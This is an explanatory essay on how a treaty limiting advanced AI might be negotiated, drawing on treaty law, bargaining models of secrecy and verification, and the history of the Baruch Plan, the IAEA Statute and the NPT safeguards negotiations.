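# Negotiating a treaty on advanced AI: who takes part, what is kept secret, and how the process shapes later enforcement

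## How a treaty is negotiated and what secrecy does to the bargaining

A treaty is a written agreement between states under international law. Some treaties, especially those that limit weapons, also set up an enforcement institution, which is one or more bodies that monitor the treaty, judge whether the parties comply and respond when they do not. The best-known example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Researchers studying a possible treaty to limit advanced artificial intelligence (AI) often use the IAEA as a starting point.

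Diplomats settle much of what a treaty body's inspectors may do before the body hires any, sometimes years before. They write those powers into the treaty in talks that some states run and others only attend. It is unclear how much this process matters in its own right. Powerful states may simply get the institution they want, and pick the participants, the secrecy and the procedure that will deliver it. In that case, what those states want explains both the process and the result, and a different process would have changed little.

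### From first talks to a working organisation

The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, sets out the basic rules of treaty-making. It covers the middle and end of the process better than the beginning, which is mostly informal.

Exploratory talks come first. *Evolution of Treaties* (Bennett, 2025) reviewed ten arms control treaties and drew on 21 interviews with negotiators, diplomats and other experts. It found that in most cases, people had worked on technical definitions and feasible verification (gathering and judging evidence on whether parties keep their obligations) for years or even decades before formal negotiations began. Negotiations on these proposals then had to wait for a political opening. Scientists, campaigners and individual diplomats can all promote an idea at this exploratory stage without anyone's permission, though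 even the rare treaty that began with campaigners needed a state to take it up.

The next step is a mandate, the decision to negotiate, which normally fixes the subject, the forum and the participants. Two governments can agree on one between themselves. For a worldwide treaty, the decision often falls to the United Nations General Assembly, whose resolutions of December 1966 and December 1967 convened the conference that wrote the Vienna Convention. The mandate's wording matters because, according to Bennett, delegates refer back to General Assembly votes throughout a negotiation, especially at the difficult points. If the mandate leaves out inspections, a reluctant delegation can cite the omission as a reason not to discuss them.

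Delegates draft the treaty under instruction from their governments. Because the matter is technical, small groups do most of the drafting, some of it late at night. The chair often decides who sits in these groups and often assembles the final text. A "chair's text" is a complete draft that the chair writes to replace one full of disputed passages. Delegations with few staff cannot follow every small group, so a state may take part in the negotiations but have little influence on the wording.

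States settle a treaty's wording when they adopt the text. Under the Vienna Convention, every state that took part in drawing up the text must generally agree to its adoption. At an international conference, however, two-thirds of the states present and voting can adopt it, unless the same majority chooses another rule. Arms control forums commonly require consensus, so any participating state can block a decision.

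Adopting a treaty does not oblige any state to carry it out, and usually signing it does not either. A state that signs subject to ratification need only refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, and this duty ends if the state makes clear that it will not join. The United Nations' *Treaty Handbook* distinguishes domestic from international ratification. At home, a government may need its legislature's approval. Internationally, it must deposit a signed instrument with the depositary, the treaty's official keeper, and only this deposit commits the state towards others. There is generally no deadline, so a legislature that took no part in the talks can keep its country out of the treaty indefinitely.

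A treaty becomes binding when it enters into force. The drafters choose the condition for this, such as ratification by a certain number of states or by named states. If they do not specify a condition, every state that negotiated the treaty must ratify it first. A state named in the condition can prevent the enforcement institution from ever existing in full by refusing to ratify. Before the treaty enters into force, a temporary preparatory commission can recruit staff, write inspection manuals and buy equipment so that an organisation is ready when it does.

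The Vienna Convention sets two more default rules. A treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it, so a state left out of the talks has no duty to follow the result. Unless the treaty provides otherwise, an amendment does not bind a party that rejects it, which makes mistakes in the original text hard to correct.

### What to compare

Negotiations differ in who takes part, in what stays secret and in their procedure.

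Participants include states, companies, scientists, international officials and civil society. Some vote, some advise, and some are outside the negotiating room. Bennett reports that sponsorship by large states is very important in most arms control treaties. Small states matter most where a treaty works by creating a taboo, and civil society has much less influence on nuclear matters than elsewhere. Procedure covers the forum, the voting rule and whose draft the delegates work from.

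Bennett's evidence is mixed on whether any of this changes outcomes. His interviewees see arms control as a system of interests, in which favourable geopolitics is essential and an unhelpful diplomat will not normally prevent a treaty. But they also say that an incompetent or partisan chair usually makes progress impossible. Professional negotiators may overrate the importance of negotiating skill, and Bennett chose his ten treaties partly for their ratifications and rates of compliance, which biases the sample towards successes.

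Secrecy in treaty negotiations takes three forms, each with different effects. Negotiators can hide the talks from the public, including their own voters and legislators. A few states can hide the talks from other states that the treaty will affect. They may even hide them from their own diplomats by using a back channel, meaning confidential talks that bypass the official delegations. Negotiators also keep technical secrets from each other, such as how a factory works or where a military programme is weak. A negotiation can involve one form of secrecy without the others.

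Five features are enough to compare the enforcement institutions that negotiations produce. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) compared five security agreements and found widely different arrangements.

1. Inspectors' access: which places they may enter, on whose request and with how much warning. The Biological Weapons Convention has no formal inspection process at all. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons can make routine visits and also challenge inspections, which are short-notice inspections of a suspected site at another party's request.
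2. Seats and votes. The IAEA's Board of Governors has 35 members, 13 of them from states with advanced nuclear technology and 22 elected for two years. The commissions under the START treaties, which cut American and Russian nuclear arsenals, had two sides and decided by consensus, so that either could block a finding against itself.
3. Confidentiality rules: what inspectors may record, who may read it and what becomes public.
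4. Response to violations. The IAEA can report a state to the United Nations Security Council but cannot impose sanctions itself.
5. Ease of amendment, including changes to technical lists. In the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate export controls on arms and dual-use goods, decisions need consensus, and critics have accused Russia of blocking updates to the control lists.

### Bargaining in front of an audience

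The standard analysis of the first kind of secrecy is *Open-door or closed-door?* (2004), by the political scientist David Stasavage. It starts from the common demand that international organisations negotiate as openly as parliaments are supposed to debate. Openness helps the public hold officials to account, and Stasavage built a game-theoretic model to study how it affects the bargaining itself.

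People at home cannot be sure that their negotiator is really fighting for them. When they can watch the talks, the negotiator can easily show loyalty by taking a hard line and holding it. Concessions look like betrayal, even where a moderate deal would serve the public better than no deal. Negotiators on both sides therefore tend to posture, and the talks may fail. When the talks are secret, the public sees only the final agreement, so tough speeches earn negotiators no credit and compromise becomes safer. But secrecy also makes negotiators less accountable, because the public cannot tell whether a weak agreement was the best available or whether its negotiator conceded more than necessary.

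Fingleton and Raith reached a similar result from different assumptions in *Open Covenants, Privately Arrived At*. In their model, the people at home doubt the negotiator's skill at reading the opponent rather than the negotiator's loyalty. When talks are public, less skilled negotiators bargain more aggressively to appear more skilled.

Stasavage tested his hypotheses on eighteenth-century disputes over publicity in national parliaments and on the later dispute over opening the deliberations of the European Council of Ministers. Neither case is an arms negotiation, where delegates speak on instructions from their governments. The audience that matters to them may be a defence ministry or a handful of senators, who see the diplomatic cables whether or not the press is present. The argument probably applies better to leaders who negotiate in public view than to technical delegations.

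When talks are closed to other states, the excluded states may be the ones the deal harms. The World Trade Organization deliberately sends disputing states into private consultations first, because they are more likely to settle there. *Measuring the Cost of Privacy*, a study of these disputes, uses product-level trade flows to argue that privacy also gives the two sides a chance to strike deals at the expense of others. In arms control, two powers could similarly agree on light inspections for themselves and strict ones for everyone else. Under the law of treaties, however, the excluded states can refuse to join.

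### How much openness a deal can stand

Technical secrets create a harder problem, because they give the parties reasons to hide things from each other even when both want an agreement. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that states don't let inspectors go wherever they like because inspectors would see more than the treaty covers. Such access could otherwise dispel the fear of secret cheating, which is the usual explanation for why arms control is rare. But a visit to confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also teach the visitors how to attack the base.

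In their model one state, B, could arm, and another, A, monitors it. Two requirements must hold at once. The first is transparency: A's chance of catching B must be high enough that cheating does not pay. In the simplest version, where A relies only on its own satellites and spies, the condition is

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(W − V) − k

The right side of the inequality is B's temptation to arm. An attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and success would give B W instead of the V it gets under punishment. The left side is what B stands to lose. S is the surplus the deal creates by sparing both sides the cost of arming or war, and δ discounts the future. B loses its reward if the attempt succeeds and becomes visible, or if it fails and A detects it. A detects a failed attempt with probability τ. If τ is high enough without B's help, the two sides can make what Coe and Vaynman call a closed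 deal. Otherwise they need an open deal, in which B raises τ by admitting inspectors or handing over data.

The second requirement, security, is that whatever A learns must not be so useful that A would do better to break the deal and exploit the information by attacking or by building up its own arms. If B foresees that A would do so, B will refuse the deal. In the model, only the leakage of secrets unrelated to compliance can rule out every deal. If inspections revealed nothing beyond compliance, some deal would always be possible, however strong B's temptation to cheat, because monitoring could always be increased far enough.

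A small example shows how, using invented figures and cruder payoffs than the model's. State B promises not to build a certain missile. If it cheats, it gains 60 if undetected and loses 40 if State A catches it. B therefore gains nothing on average from cheating once the chance of detection reaches 60%, since 0.6 × 40 equals 0.4 × 60. A values the deal at 30, so it will stay in as long as the secrets it learns are worth no more than 30 to it. B's missile plant might be a separate site, or it might share buildings with other military work.

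| Access for state A | Chance of detecting cheating | Value to A of secrets learned, separate plant | Value to A of secrets learned, shared plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites only | 20% | 2 | 2 |
| Written reports | 40% | 5 | 15 |
| Scheduled visits | 65% | 12 | 38 |
| Short-notice visits | 85% | 22 | 60 |
| Anywhere, any time | 99% | 40 | 90 |

At the separate plant, scheduled visits and short-notice visits both work because each detects cheating often enough to deter it and exposes secrets worth less than 30. No option works at the shared plant. Reports are safe but too weak to deter cheating, and the least intrusive access that would deter it exposes secrets worth 38.

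Changing the treaty can restore an acceptable level of monitoring. Suppose it allows B a hundred missiles instead of none, so that a few hidden extras are worth only 20. The necessary chance of detection drops to one in three, and written reports suffice even for the shared plant. Coe and Vaynman likewise argue that a limit of a hundred nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero. The treaty could also provide for managed access, which lets the inspected party shield unrelated secrets while still answering the inspectors' question. This might cut the loss from scheduled visits from 38 to 25, which is below the ceiling.

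The historical evidence comes from three settings, including Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War and the great powers between the world wars. Iraq suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. Coe and Vaynman attribute this to Saddam Hussein's belief that the United States would use what inspectors saw to overthrow him. Between the wars, Britain resisted the inspections that a general arms limit would have required because it feared exposing its weaknesses, while France would not accept a limit without them. The most successful limits covered the building of large warships, which each navy could verify by ordinary espionage.

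Other scholars put more weight on domestic politics, where hawks can always call verification inadequate. Coe and Vaynman reply that hawks have this power because the access that would satisfy them is too dangerous to grant. The reply is fair but hard to test, since both accounts predict the same refusals. Their figure of almost 40% of all arming in two centuries measures the total size of the three arms races, and the share that the trade-off caused could be a good deal smaller.

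The model's most important simplification for a negotiation is that both states know the payoffs. Real negotiators hide them. B cannot explain why a hall is sensitive without disclosing part of what it wants to protect, and A cannot easily tell a real secret from a pretext. If no level of access meets both requirements, better procedure will not produce a treaty. If several do, as with the separate plant, the talks decide whether inspectors get scheduled or short-notice visits, and who takes part and under what rules could make a real difference to that choice.

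### What an AI treaty might monitor

The data centre, a building full of specialised chips, is AI's nearest equivalent to a missile plant. Developers produce the most capable AI models through training runs, which use thousands of these chips to fit a model to very large amounts of data. A treaty could require states to account for the chips, declare the data centres, or report training runs above a certain amount of computation. It could also rely on tests of the models themselves. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) gives the example of a rule that training must stop once a model reaches a set score on an agreed benchmark of cyberattack ability.

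In *Proving the Negative* (2026), Daley applied Coe and Vaynman's argument to an imagined agreement between the United States and China that requires each to declare large training runs in advance. Data centres are fairly easy to find because they are big and use a lot of power, but the same machines may serve permitted research, commercial products and military or intelligence work. To check one training run, a monitor might want chip inventories, usage records and network traffic, and could learn from them how fast the other state can mobilise computing power and where its bottlenecks lie. Better instruments do not necessarily help, because a technology that improves monitoring may also improve espionage, as Jane Vaynman argued in *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021). Daley adds that the inspected state must also worry about what future AI systems could infer from stored data.

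Baker is more hopeful. Nearly all states have disclosed where their nuclear energy facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other the locations of their nuclear weapon bases. He concludes that secrecy about AI could become as manageable as nuclear secrecy, provided that engineers develop ways to check chips without reading the data on them. According to Daley, researchers had shown by August 2026 how to measure and reduce leakage of such data in six limited verification tasks, but this does not establish that the methods would work across a whole treaty against a hostile state. Computation is also an imperfect measure, because newer techniques can add abilities to a model after training by letting it compute for longer when it answers.

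Private companies hold much of the evidence. AI laboratories know what they trained and how the model performed in tests, cloud providers keep the usage records, and chip makers know what they sold and to whom. Companies cannot be parties to a treaty between states, so in Daley's scheme national law would require them to keep tamper-evident records, which a joint secretariat would compare with other information. The companies' secrets differ from the government's and from one another's. A diplomat who offers inspectors access to a training cluster is offering something a company owns, and may know less than the company about what the inspectors would see.

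## From the Baruch Plan to the International Atomic Energy Agency, 1946 to 1957

In the decade after Hiroshima, governments tried twice to create an international authority over nuclear energy. The first attempt, in 1946, aimed to abolish nuclear weapons and ended without a treaty. The second began with a speech by President Eisenhower in 1953 and led to the IAEA, which opened in 1957. The second attempt started small, with a few states and a modest task, but much else had changed since the first, so starting small may not be why it worked.

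### The design of 1946

In November 1945, the leaders of the United States, Britain and Canada adopted a policy of nuclear secrecy until an effective system of international control existed. They also decided to buy up all available uranium, according to Goldschmidt's *When the IAEA was born*. A month later, the Soviet Union agreed to a United Nations Atomic Energy Commission that would draw up such a system. It insisted that the commission work under the Security Council, where each of the five permanent members has a veto. Washington and London accepted this condition, according to David Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*. Fischer took part in the negotiations of the 1950s and then worked at the agency until 1981.

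The American government still had to decide what to propose. Secretary of State James Byrnes appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, and David Lilienthal, who had run a large public power authority. The committee gave the design work to a board of scientists and company executives, who served as consultants and were led by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer. The others knew very little about atomic energy. Oppenheimer taught them the subject and wrote most of the draft, according to *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of what early nuclear diplomacy can teach about controlling later technologies.

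In the Acheson-Lilienthal report, finished in March 1946, the consultants concluded that inspection alone would not work. A plant that makes nuclear fuel for civilian use can also bring a country close to a bomb. If every government may run such plants, inspectors have to guess what each one intends, and a government that expels them already has the plants it needs to make a bomb. The consultants therefore wanted an international Atomic Development Authority to own and run every dangerous activity, from uranium mines to the plants that make fissile material, the explosive part of a bomb. States could keep safer reactors under licence. A government that mined its own uranium would then be breaking the rules whatever its reasons, which is much easier for inspectors to establish than intent.

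The authority would spread its plants across several countries, so that no single state would hold them all if the system collapsed. The United States would keep its weapons programme until the authority was working and then hand over its bombs and plants in stages. According to an article from Los Alamos National Laboratory, the scheme relied on openness and cooperation for enforcement rather than on immediate punishment. The scheme also relied on Oppenheimer's mistaken belief that an added isotope could make reactor fuel useless for weapons but still good for power stations, so that states could safely handle it themselves.

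### Baruch's changes and the December vote

President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American plan to the commission. Baruch may have wanted to be seen as its author, and he changed it substantially. On 14 June 1946, he told the delegates they had to choose "between the quick and the dead" (Williams 2005).

Baruch left mining and refining to private industry. He demanded swift and certain punishment for violators, which could include atomic attack, and he wanted to abolish the veto on atomic matters so that no permanent member could shield itself from punishment. He also wanted a survey of Soviet raw materials as a first step.

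The survey made the bargain heavily favor the United States. The Soviet Union would have disclosed secret information before the United States gave up anything, and Washington could then have stopped the process and kept its bombs and what it had learned. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a hidden American veto. It also fits Coe and Vaynman's account of why states refuse inspection.

In public, however, the two sides argued mostly about the formal veto. Zaidi and Dafoe think the veto was probably strategically worthless, because the only real sanction against a great power would have been the threat of war.

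The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied on 19 June with the opposite sequence. States would first sign a ban on nuclear weapons and destroy all existing ones within three months. Controls would come later, domestic law would set the penalties, and the veto would stay. Only the United States had any bombs to destroy. Each side was asking the other to give up its advantage first and trust it to do its part later.

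In December 1946, ten delegations on the commission voted for the American plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Everyone understood the abstentions as an effective veto, since a system of control without the Soviet Union made little sense. In June 1947, the Soviet Union proposed reports and inspections for national nuclear programmes, including its own and the American one. Fischer finds this system similar to the one the Non-Proliferation Treaty introduced two decades later for states without nuclear weapons. The United States and its allies rejected the Soviet proposal as too weak. By the end of 1949, after 200 sessions, the commission had given up.

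### What secrecy hid

General Leslie Groves, who ran the wartime bomb project, had more influence over American policy than his office alone would have given him, because he controlled the information. From November 1945, he usually predicted that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. He based this estimate on his belief that the United States and its allies could corner the world's uranium, but he kept this reasoning to himself because he regarded the purchases as a state secret. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw wartime science policy, had warned in 1944 that other countries could catch up in about four years, but the rules that kept each part of the project separate prevented them from arguing the point properly. Truman believed Groves, but the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

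The mistake affected the negotiations because a government that expects a twenty-year monopoly has less reason to trade it away. Groves also nearly stopped Lilienthal's board of consultants from forming by recommending his own technical advisers instead.

Secrecy misled even the armed forces. A January 1946 war plan called for 196 atomic bombs, including reserves, but the United States had only about seven at the end of that year. The public knew even less. In surveys from September 1945, about 70% of Americans did not want to share the secret of the bomb, although 90% doubted the country could keep it for long. Support for international control dropped sharply after news of Soviet atomic spies broke in February 1946. Zaidi and Dafoe think Groves may have been the source of the story, though they also name the FBI as a possibility.

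At the end of July 1946, Congress passed the McMahon Act, which prohibited exchanging information on industrial uses of atomic energy with other nations until effective safeguards existed. Other delegations had to judge an American plan for an international authority that would run nuclear plants, but American officials could not tell most of them in any detail how such plants worked. The law also made it almost impossible for the United States to surrender its weapons early without new legislation.

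Better information might have corrected the twenty-year estimate, but it probably wouldn't have saved the treaty. Stalin had ordered an all-out bomb programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented his plan. By mid-1946, both governments were negotiating largely for propaganda. Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning several causes were each enough to produce it. They rely mainly on American history because less is known about Soviet decisions. Historians still disagree about how sincere Baruch was. The foreword to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* presents the plan as a serious attempt at control, while some historians Zaidi and Dafoe cite see it as a propaganda exercise from the start.

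### A smaller offer to Moscow

Eisenhower asked for much less in his speech to the General Assembly on 8 December 1953. He proposed that the nuclear powers donate some of their uranium and fissile material to a new agency, which would store it and distribute it for peaceful uses. He presented it as an advantage that work could begin without a complete system of worldwide inspection. Stalin had died in March, the Soviet Union and Britain now had bombs, and American officials had concluded that it was too late to verify that neither superpower was hiding weapons.

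Eisenhower wanted the details worked out in private. The US State Department's *History of IAEA Negotiations*, a confidential paper from October 1956, since declassified, describes what followed. In January 1954, Secretary of State John Foster Dulles handed the Soviet ambassador a note suggesting bilateral talks. The Soviet side agreed to talk if every second meeting dealt with a ban on the use of nuclear weapons. In April, Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov also objected on technical grounds that power reactors produce weapons material as a by-product, so an agency that spread reactors would increase the supply.

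Gerard Smith, an American official, later recalled having to explain to Dulles that Molotov was right. When the Soviets asked how the United States proposed to stop the spread of such material, the Americans' best answer was that "ways could be found".

In its confidential notes, the Soviet Union repeated for months the demand for a ban that it was making in public, even though negotiators are supposed to find it easier to compromise in private. The two governments agreed to publish the correspondence in September 1954, and by the end of November the Soviet Union had dropped the ban as a condition for talks on peaceful uses. Confidentiality may have helped each side learn the other's technical worries, but the main Soviet concession came after it had ended.

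On 1 May 1954, the United States told the Soviet Union that it would create the agency with or without Soviet participation. On 18 July 1955, the Soviet government agreed to join the negotiations and offered 50 kilograms of fissile material.

### From eight states to eighty-two

By then, the United States had spent months on a draft with seven other countries. It had first approached Britain and Canada, its closest nuclear partners, then France and the uranium producers Belgium and South Africa, and later Australia and Portugal. The United States, Britain and Canada formed an inner drafting committee that worked from a British text.

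American officials considered adding India and Brazil early on. They knew that the group of eight had no Latin American member and that only Australia and South Africa came from the regions of Asia and Africa. They also expected a wider group to win more support. But some felt that eight members were already rather many for drafting, and speed mattered more. To save time, the head of the American team also wanted a broad constitution that left difficult details for the agency to settle later.

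The eight had planned to collect comments from other governments, revise the text and then invite those governments to join. In August 1955 the State Department sent the draft to all 84 members of the United Nations and its specialised agencies. In the General Assembly that autumn, many of them complained that they had too little say, and the eight promised an international conference. The Soviet Union proposed its own meeting of experts. In response to this pressure, and to keep the Soviet Union from taking the initiative, the United States invited it, Czechoslovakia, India and Brazil to join the drafting group in October 1955.

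The twelve states met in Washington from 27 February to 18 April 1956. They kept the basic structure of the eight-state draft but changed several clauses, and a few more changed at the conference that followed. Fischer identifies who proposed some of the most important additions.

| Provision in the Statute | Who proposed it | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed inspection powers | United States | Twelve-state group |
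| Inspection limited to what is relevant to a project or arrangement | India | Twelve-state group |
| Board seats based on technical standing and region | India | Twelve-state group |
| Reports to the Security Council on questions of international security | Soviet Union | Twelve-state group |
| Help for members in finding outside finance for projects | Brazil | Twelve-state group |
| Exchange and training of scientists | Poland | 1956 conference |

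The Soviet addition reversed Baruch's position. If the agency found a serious violation, the matter would go to a body in which the Soviet Union had a veto.

The conference opened at the United Nations in New York on 20 September 1956, and 82 states took part. The twelve had also written its draft rules of procedure. An amendment needed a two-thirds majority, and delegations had little time to propose one. The twelve generally defended their text together and warned the others against upsetting a delicate balance. According to Goldschmidt, 81 states adopted the Statute on 23 October. Bechhoefer and Stein (1957) report in *Atoms for Peace* that 70 signed it three days later. The final version gave slightly more power to the General Conference, where every member has a seat, but otherwise stayed close to the draft.

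The twelve drafting states also kept control of the next stage, setting up the organisation. Under Annex I of the Statute, the preparatory commission consisted of those twelve states and six others that the conference chose.

### Who would judge violations

The agency's Board of Governors has unusual power for a United Nations body. It approves safeguards agreements, appoints inspectors and decides whether a state has broken its obligations. The General Conference can send a budget back with recommendations but cannot rewrite it. In most specialised agencies, the full membership makes the final decisions.

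All of this made seats on the Board valuable. The eight states first considered giving votes in proportion to contributions, but their experts advised that nobody could value the contributions reliably. They also considered naming permanent members, and all eight wanted to be named. They eventually proposed a board of 16, with five seats for the leading contributors of fissile material and technical assistance, five shared among eight uranium producers, and six elected by the General Conference.

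India suggested a different method in the twelve-state group. It divided the world into eight regions. The five members "most advanced in the technology of atomic energy" would have seats for as long as they kept that status, and so would the most advanced member in each region that the top five did not cover. The Statute named no countries, but the negotiators knew which ones they meant:

- The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada were the top five.
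- Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan and Australia would represent the other five regions.
- Belgium and Portugal would alternate in one seat as uranium producers, and Czechoslovakia and Poland in another.
- One seat would rotate among four Nordic countries as suppliers of technical assistance.
- The General Conference would elect ten more members, with attention to regional balance.

This formula gave the Board 23 seats. Nine of the twelve drafting states could expect to sit on the Board continuously, and the other three every second year. The Board has since grown, but the formula remains. Of the states that had continuous seats in 1956, only South Africa lost its place, from 1977 to 1995.

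The agency depended on a few countries for uranium and expertise, so those countries would probably have secured a privileged position under any procedure. But India and Brazil were not leading suppliers, and under the eight-state draft they would have had to compete for one of six elected seats. They got lasting seats after they joined the drafting group and India wrote the formula.

### Article XII and its limits

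The eight states had provided for inspection only in general terms. Before the Washington meeting, officials from the State Department, the Defense Department and the US Atomic Energy Commission drew up a much more detailed system. It contained the minimum controls that they thought necessary before the United States could supply the agency with nuclear material. They modelled it on the agreements that Washington was already signing with individual countries, and it became Article XII of the Statute. It allows the agency to:

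1. examine the design of a nuclear plant before approving it;
2. require operating records and regular reports;
3. approve the method for reprocessing used fuel, a chemical treatment that recovers plutonium;
4. require a state to deposit surplus plutonium with the agency;
5. send inspectors, who have access "at all times to all places and data" and to anyone who works with the safeguarded items.

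Inspectors report violations to the Director General, who must inform the Board. If the Board agrees that a state has broken its obligations, it must report this to all members, the Security Council and the General Assembly. The agency can also impose some penalties of its own, short of economic sanctions.

India objected to most of this. Its delegates wanted to leave the subject for the agency to negotiate later with individual governments, case by case. They also wanted to exempt natural uranium, which India planned to use in a research reactor called CIRUS. France supported them on uranium, partly because it resented American efforts to keep it from building a bomb. The Soviet Union generally tried to limit the agency's responsibilities too, although in October 1955 it had told Washington that the agency should have inspectors. The United States, Britain and Canada defended the text with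 the support of most of the group. India did get one phrase accepted, which limited the agency's rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement" in question.

The argument continued in New York, where several developing countries compared the safeguards to colonial rule. They objected most strongly to depositing plutonium. Under the article the conference adopted, a state may keep the plutonium it needs for reactors it is running or building, and the agency can demand only the rest.

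Because of India's phrase, "all places" in the rest of the article means only places connected with a particular project. Article II of the *Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency* has the same limit, since it requires the agency to ensure only that help it provides, requests, supervises or controls serves no military purpose. Joining created only one legal obligation, to pay a share of the agency's costs. A member could therefore buy a reactor directly from another country and make plutonium in it for weapons without breaching the Statute.

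In practice, the agency had few projects to inspect. By the end of 1959, the United States had signed nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries. Many members of Congress preferred direct deals because they could choose the recipients and apply American safeguards, whereas the agency might pass material to Soviet allies. During the 1960s, most IAEA safeguards began when the two parties to such a deal asked the agency to take over the inspections. Agreements under the Non-Proliferation Treaty became the usual route only from 1970. The discovery of Iraq's secret weapons programme in 1991 showed that these agreements also had gaps.

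The American negotiators did not know whether their inspection system would work. While they prepared for the 1956 conference, experts were still discussing whether to mark nuclear material with radioactive tracers, and by some estimates a single plant would need an enormous number of inspectors. John Hall, who directed international activities at the US Atomic Energy Commission, asked whether the country should abandon the policy. He decided against it because other suppliers would take over and might care less about misuse. The negotiators therefore settled the inspectors' legal powers before anyone had a tested way of inspecting.

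### Did starting small make the difference?

Bechhoefer (1959), in *Negotiating the Statute of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, considers the talks' success the most significant thing about them. They produced an organisation that still exists, but they did not achieve Eisenhower's main aim, the bank that would gradually draw material out of weapons programmes. The United States pledged 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235 and offered to match what others gave. The Soviet Union pledged 50 kilograms and Britain 20. During Eisenhower's presidency, the American arsenal grew from about 1,200 warheads to 18,700.

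The group that negotiated in 1946 was not especially large either. Judging by its votes that December, the commission had twelve delegations, the same number as the group that completed the draft Statute ten years later. A small board of consultants had also written the first American proposal in 1946. The failure of this first attempt suggests that a small group is not enough to secure agreement.

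The difference in aims explains more. Baruch's plan would have ended the Soviet bomb programme and eventually the American arsenal, and would have opened Soviet territory to a foreign survey. The Statute did not require either superpower to disarm or to admit inspectors to military sites, and most other governments expected to gain from it. Enthusiasm was high and much of the technical secrecy had gone by August 1955, when some 1,500 delegates attended a United Nations conference in Geneva on the future of atomic energy. France even published its method for recovering plutonium there.

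Soviet policy had changed too. Fischer thinks such an agreement would have been inconceivable in Stalin's last years. The Soviet Union agreed to negotiate while the drafting group still had eight members, so the group's later expansion cannot explain that decision. The negotiating process may have influenced Soviet policy afterwards. Between July and October 1955, Moscow moved from favouring an agency that would mainly put suppliers in touch with buyers to accepting one that held nuclear material and controlled its use. The State Department called this a radical change and thought a week of technical talks on safeguards in Geneva might have contributed.

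The best argument for starting with a few states is that it gave the eight leverage over the Soviet Union. Because they were ready to proceed alone, the Soviet Union could no longer prevent the agency by staying away, and it had to join if it wanted to influence the text. This worked because an agency for sharing civilian technology could function without Soviet participation, whereas an agreement to limit the two superpowers' weapons would have required it, however few states had drafted the text.

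Elisabeth Röhrlich, a historian at the University of Vienna who wrote *Inspectors for Peace*, a history of the IAEA, is wary of treating any of this as a model for AI. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she responds to public figures such as Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who have cited the agency as a precedent. She argues that history offers lessons but no blueprints, and points out that Eisenhower's proposal was partly a bid for leadership, which also helped to legitimise nuclear technology and draw attention away from the bomb. She acknowledges common objections to the comparison, including the much larger role of private companies in AI and the claim in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI* (Afina and Lewis, 2023) that there was no hard scientific evidence of a catastrophic risk from AI.

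But Röhrlich disagrees with people who say that nuclear technology, unlike AI, has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses. She argues that most nuclear crises began with disputes over where that line lay, and that governments had to negotiate it. India's resistance to controls on natural uranium fits this account. She also argues that governments adopted the controls they could agree on rather than the most foolproof ones available. The record from 1946 to 1956 supports her, though what governments could agree on depended partly on who was drafting. The original eight's draft would not have assured India a seat on the Board that judges violations.

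## The Non-Proliferation Treaty: inspection rules written by the inspected

Under the IAEA's Statute, a member could build nuclear plants that no inspector had a right to visit. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 5 March 1970, closed most of that gap for states without nuclear weapons. They promised not to make or acquire such weapons and to accept safeguards on all nuclear material in their peaceful activities. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote the core of the treaty in private but did not settle how inspections would work. An IAEA committee wrote the inspection rules after the treaty took effect, and its members included the countries that expected the most inspections.

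### A draft with a blank article

The treaty was formally negotiated in the Eighteen Nation Committee on Disarmament in Geneva, which the two superpowers had created by agreement in 1961. Five members came from NATO, five from the Warsaw Pact and eight from nonaligned countries such as India, Brazil and Sweden. France left its seat empty, and West Germany and Japan had no seats. The American and Soviet representatives were permanent co-chairs. Attempts to set up working groups failed, and the co-chairs worked out the treaty in their own meetings, according to the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018), a once-secret internal history.

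For several years the United States and the Soviet Union argued mostly about a proposed NATO nuclear force, which Soviet leaders feared would give West Germany access to nuclear weapons. By the spring of 1967 they had agreed on the two basic promises, not to pass on nuclear weapons and not to acquire them, but they still disagreed about inspection.

The obstacle was Euratom, the European Community's nuclear organisation, which had its own inspectors and owned all the fissile material for peaceful use in its six member countries. The Soviet Union dismissed Euratom's inspections as "self-inspection" and wanted a single system under the IAEA. The members wanted the IAEA to check Euratom's work rather than repeat it. France complicated this because it belonged to Euratom but would not sign the treaty. In June 1967 it told Washington that it would take no part in any arrangement between Euratom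 and the IAEA, and American diplomats disagreed about whether Euratom could conclude an arrangement without France.

Commercial rivalry made the legal dispute worse. West Germany feared that France would escape all controls if Euratom broke up, and an Italian official thought nuclear investors might then prefer France. Japanese industry disliked the existing IAEA rules and worried that the Soviet draft would lock those rules in and open every plant to inspectors. The superpowers would not carry the same burden. Soviet Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko told the Americans that safeguards on Soviet plants were out of the question and acknowledged that the treaty was discriminatory.

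In May 1967 William Foster, the American co-chair, suggested presenting the articles that the American and Soviet delegations had agreed on and leaving the rest blank. He also wanted to hold back an article on the right to peaceful nuclear energy as a later concession, because he preferred that the other countries argue about it rather than attack compulsory safeguards. The Soviet side wanted the article included, and Foster gave way. On 24 August the two delegations submitted separate but identical drafts that left Article III, on safeguards, blank.

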